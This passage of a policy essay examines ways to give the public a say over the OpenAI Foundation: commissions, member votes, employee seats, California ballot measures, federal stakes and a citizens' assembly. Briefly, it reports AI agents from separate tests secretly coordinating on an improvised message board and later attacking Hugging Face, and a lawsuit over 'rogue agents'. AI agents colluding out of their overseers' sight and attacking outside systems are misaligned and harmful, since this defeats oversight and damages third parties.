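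OpenAI never held such an election. Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, brought up the remark again in May 2024, when OpenAI announced a safety committee that included Altman. Altman has since suggested that major governments and trusted international institutions write a document setting out what AI systems may and may not do, which developers would follow. That would give governments a say over the systems, but OpenAI's board would still choose its own members. When OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control, Axios found it unclear how humanity would get a say in running the company, and that remains unclear.

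### What OpenAI asked the public in 2025

OpenAI has held one sizable public consultation about its nonprofit, through a commission it set up in April 2025 to advise on the nonprofit's future. OpenAI (2025) described that future mainly in terms of philanthropy. At the time, the company still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Fortune (2025) reported that the commission was partly meant to signal that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere."

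Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta was one of its five members. Over three months, the commission heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, which it said represented over 7 million Americans (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, 2025). That is about 2% of the US population and less than 0.1% of the world's. The commissioners acknowledged that AI affects the whole world but said they had started with the communities they knew best. They also reported that some of those communities distrusted the process.

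Most of their ten recommendations concerned money. They wanted an emergency fund for struggling community groups, spending on AI literacy, and term limits for the staff who award grants. On governance, they wanted directors who put the mission first, strong rules on conflicts of interest, continued supervision by the attorneys general, and a public record of how people's comments had changed the nonprofit's decisions. They also recommended advisory bodies and built-in ways to dissent, but did not ask for public seats on the board.

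The recommendations were not binding, as Newsday noted. In its reply, OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners, promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership," and adopted none of the recommendations by name. The Commission may well have influenced the nonprofit's grants that year, but any influence on who controls OpenAI is harder to see. The restructuring agreements that October required public reports and rules on conflicts of interest, but the Commission, unlike the attorneys general, had no power to insist on them.

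### Letting members vote

Delaware law would let OpenAI's nonprofit give outsiders a binding vote by making them members.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, comes close to letting the public choose its directors. Volunteer editors vote on candidates for some of its board seats, but the foundation has no legal members, and its board makes the final appointments. In December 2015 the board removed James Heilman, a trustee the editors had selected. Soon afterwards it announced two trustees of its own choosing, Kelly Battles and Arnnon Geshuri. According to The Signpost (2016), Wikipedia's community newspaper, another trustee defended the choice as the result of "wide input from different stakeholders," but at least one employee objected. Editors protested, and Geshuri stepped down within weeks. In 2017 the editors voted Heilman back onto the board.

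The editors could not stop the board from removing their trustee, but they could embarrass it and eventually get him back. They had this influence partly because they write the encyclopedia, and the foundation would have very little without them. OpenAI does not depend on volunteers in this way.

It is also unclear who OpenAI's members would be. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but they are only part of humanity. They don't include people who can't afford it, people in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it, or many of those whose jobs it may replace. Users might also vote as customers and favour whoever promised them a better model sooner.

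Turnout would probably be low, which would make capture easier. If 500 million people could vote and 1% did, an organised group of 2.5 million could choose the winners. That group might be a government's supporters or a rival's customers, or it might be mostly fake accounts run by AI agents. Checking everyone's identity would help but would mean collecting a lot of sensitive information. A nominating committee could make sure candidates understood the technology, but the committee would hold much of the power.

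### Seats for employees and other affected groups

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The chair, who normally comes from the stockholders' side, has a second vote to break ties. Large German companies have operated under this rule since 1976, so a company can function with employee directors. But these directors may not protect outsiders, since employees had half the seats on Volkswagen's board when the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests.

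Employee directors may also be powerless against a controlling owner. Novo Nordisk's four employee directors could not stop the foundation that controls the company from replacing most of the board in 2025.

A director elected by OpenAI's staff would probably hear about problems early. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that agents from separate tests were communicating on an improvised message board, but nobody understood how serious this was. The agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. Engineers might have mentioned the message board to a colleague on the Foundation's board more readily than to a committee of outsiders.

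But many of OpenAI's employees own shares in it, and in 2023 nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. A director they elected would probably have taken his side. OpenAI could let only its safety researchers vote, but they depend on management for their jobs, and there might be few enough of them for management to guess how each voted.

Giving seats to other groups would require deciding which groups. Teachers, artists, people who lose their jobs to AI, and people in poor countries who have no organisation to speak for them all have a good claim. A teachers' representative would also be tempted to bargain for teachers, although her fiduciary duty would be to the mission as a whole. The Foundation's board could already appoint people from these groups without changing its rules, but they would owe their seats to the board unless the bylaws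 gave each group the right to choose a director.

### Public appointments and the attempts in California

A public or scientific institution could name some of the directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg. An academy is a promising choice for an AI developer because it can judge expertise and doesn't have to win elections. But conflicts of interest are a greater risk than in the Danish case, because scientists who understand advanced AI often have ties to the companies that build it.

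Politicians could appoint directors with more democratic authority, at least over their own voters. But a governor of California answers to about 0.5% of the world's population, and might appoint directors who would protect local jobs, which Pennsylvania's attorney general wanted to do at Hershey.

Most recent proposals in California would have put a public body above the board or blocked its decisions, rather than adding public directors. In March 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a bill to stop large startup nonprofits from selling more than $100 million of their assets or converting to for-profit corporations. The bill didn't name OpenAI, but its terms would cover the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025). Ten days later Papan replaced the entire text with provisions on aircraft liens, as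 Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. When the bill reached the governor in August 2026, it dealt with lawsuits and liens, according to LegiScan's *CA AB501*.

Campaigners then tried to go directly to voters. In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao filed a ballot measure with support from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the original version would have created a state board of seven to nine people, including a Nobel laureate, two professors and up to two former employees of the organisations it supervised. The board could have reversed conversions made as far back as January 2024.

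The California Attorney General's official summary of the amended version, *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), describes a board of seven appointed experts. Nonprofits that control a converted company would have to appoint independent directors, and AI developers covered by the measure would need the board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. This approval power would be much stronger than the power to choose a few directors, because the state board could refuse permission even if the Foundation's directors disagreed. But seven people would be deciding for everyone affected, and the company would have a strong incentive to lobby whoever appointed them. The state estimated that the measure could cost from millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that fees and penalties on the organisations it regulated would cover most of this.

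The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures by late June to qualify for the November 2026 ballot and does not seem to have qualified. A related proposal for a state AI safety commission also failed to reach the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Another proposal, described in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, would have regulated AI companies incorporated as public benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law." Read literally, that wording might have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware corporations.

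The EyesOnOpenAI coalition of California labour, charitable and civic groups mainly wanted an independent charity to hold the nonprofit's wealth. In April 2025 it petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to halt OpenAI's conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and told the company to transfer their full value to independent nonprofits. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the assets at up to $300 billion. The coalition met Bonta in May and sent him an urgent letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. He let the restructuring go ahead in October, with the assets still in OpenAI's own foundation.

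The coalition later asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, as Russell reported in *The Sacramento Bee*. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the whole agreement, partly because Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) claims some credit for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. That seems plausible, since OpenAI said talks with civic leaders had influenced the decision. Bonta sued OpenAI in November over its rogue agents, not over who sits on its board.

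### What a 5% federal stake would carry

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering federal stakes in leading AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). OpenAI reportedly proposed that each company give up 5%. The companies would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, which would distribute the economic benefit to citizens (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI had outlined such a fund in an April policy paper. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. The proposal emerged days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware, so the government evidently did not need shares to influence a release.

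OpenAI has not said whether the donated shares would carry votes. The 9.9% stake that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 is a precedent for shares with very little influence. Intel announced that the government would get no board seat and would vote with the company's directors on most matters.

Votes would give the government little power at OpenAI, because stockholders other than the Foundation can remove a director but not appoint one. If OpenAI issued new voting shares to the fund and the Foundation's stake fell from 22.3% to about 21.2%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 85% of the other stockholders' votes, down from 86%. The government could not remove a director alone, or block a removal that all the other investors supported.

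The government's right to sue could matter more than its votes. With a 5% stake, it could sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public's interests, even if its shares carried no votes, because Delaware requires only a 2% stake. It couldn't do so if it had agreed not to sue, and such a suit would be hard to win in any case.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, filed in June, would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which would require a return of roughly 5%. At OpenAI, half the ordinary votes would not let the fund appoint any directors unless the law also overrode the Class N stock.

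A golden share, a single share with a veto over certain decisions, would give a government more control for less money. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel bought the company. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto. In that case the veto protected local jobs. A president with a veto over OpenAI's releases could use it to stop a dangerous model or to punish the company for a political disagreement. The government would also have reasons not to delay a release, because it buys OpenAI's models and, if it owned shares, would lose money from a delay. Most of the world's people can't vote in American elections, so they would have no electoral say in how a president used the veto.

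OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to issue most new stock that would let its holders vote for directors.

### An assembly drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people, usually adjusted to match the population by age, sex and region, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly to set limits on AI and a universal bill of rights, with local assemblies to write policies for particular places.

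Ireland has a good record with this method. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The government had promised to respond in parliament to each of the assembly's recommendations, so ministers could not quietly ignore them. France's experience was more disappointing. President Macron promised to put forward the climate proposals of 150 randomly selected citizens without filtering them, but then rejected some and weakened others.

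Random selection avoids several problems of elections. Nobody can buy votes in advance from people who don't yet know they will serve, and low turnout matters less because organisers can adjust the sample. But most people invited decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested or trusting. Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers also has a lot of influence. The *Fortune* proposal would let assembly members use AI to help them understand the subject, which would create a conflict of interest if OpenAI supplied the AI.

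### Two of eleven directors

Suppose two of the OpenAI Foundation's nine dual directors leave and a citizens' assembly fills their seats, keeping the board at eleven directors. An independent organiser sends invitations around the world and draws 100 people from those who accept. If the assembly matches the world's population, it will have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Some members could face pressure from their governments, so the organiser would need to keep their names and votes secret.

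Anyone without recent financial ties to an AI developer may apply for the two seats. The assembly hears from OpenAI, its critics and independent researchers, and interviews the candidates over several weekends. The two directors serve for three years, after which a new assembly decides whether to keep them. The assembly can also send the board written recommendations each year, and the board must publish its answer and reasons.

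The assembly could not order its directors to vote a certain way, because they would owe their fiduciary duty to the Foundation and its mission. They would have to use their own judgment even if all 100 members disagreed. The public could therefore choose directors but not instruct them, much as with a member of parliament.

The Foundation's board would have seven dual directors and four who served only the nonprofit: Kolter, Christiano and the two newcomers. The table assumes that decisions need a simple majority of all directors unless it gives another rule, and that the Safety and Security Committee still has three dual directors.

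| Decision | Votes needed | What the two new directors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace OpenAI Group's directors | 6 of 11 | Succeed only if Kolter, Christiano and two dual directors joined them |
| Give up the Class N stock | 6 of 11 | Delay and object, but the seven dual directors could approve it alone |
| Give up the Class N stock, under a new two-thirds rule | 8 of 11 | Block it together with Kolter and Christiano |
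| Halt a release, without seats on the committee | 3 of 5 on the committee | Argue for it, without a vote |
| Halt a release, after joining the committee | 4 of 7 on the committee | Halt it together with Kolter and Christiano |
| Raise ChatGPT's price or lobby against a law | None; the company decides | Complain to the company's directors |
| Sue over a breach of charitable trust | None | Either could sue alone, after notifying the attorney general |

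Two new directors would achieve little through their board votes alone, but if they also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, they could decide whether OpenAI releases a model. Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model is unusually good at hacking, and the three dual directors want to release it while Kolter and Christiano want another month of tests. Today the committee would probably approve the release by three votes to two. If the two new members sided with Kolter and Christiano, it could delay the release by four votes to three.

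The newcomers might not understand the test results, though, and would then have to decide whom to trust. If they nearly always followed Kolter and Christiano, the assembly would in effect have given each researcher a second vote. That might be good for safety, but it is not quite what people mean by public control. Technical advisers of their own would help the newcomers judge the results.

The dual directors would still have a majority of the Foundation's board and could presumably respond by taking the two newcomers off the committee. They might even remove the newcomers from the board, as four of OpenAI's six directors did to Altman and Brockman in 2023. The bylaws would therefore have to say that only an assembly or a court could remove these two directors, and that the board could not change this rule without the consent of at least one of them.

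The same kind of consent could apply to giving up the Class N stock, changing the mission, or reducing the committee's authority. This seems the most useful version of the design, because the dual directors' conflicts of interest are worst in these decisions and there is normally time to consult an assembly. It would also avoid the risk of two people with little technical knowledge delaying an urgent safety measure.

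Delaware law probably allows all of this, and nothing in the published restructuring agreements appears to forbid it. The Foundation would have to tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Letting an assembly choose a majority of the Foundation's directors might also count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice to California. Some investors may have a contractual right to object, but their contracts with OpenAI are mostly secret. Even without such a right, investors could ask for a weaker committee before providing more money.

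The current directors would also have to agree. Even with Kolter and Christiano in favour, at least four of the nine dual directors would have to vote for the change, knowing that two of the nine would lose their seats. They have little reason to do this voluntarily, but California could ask for the change when negotiating a settlement of its lawsuit.
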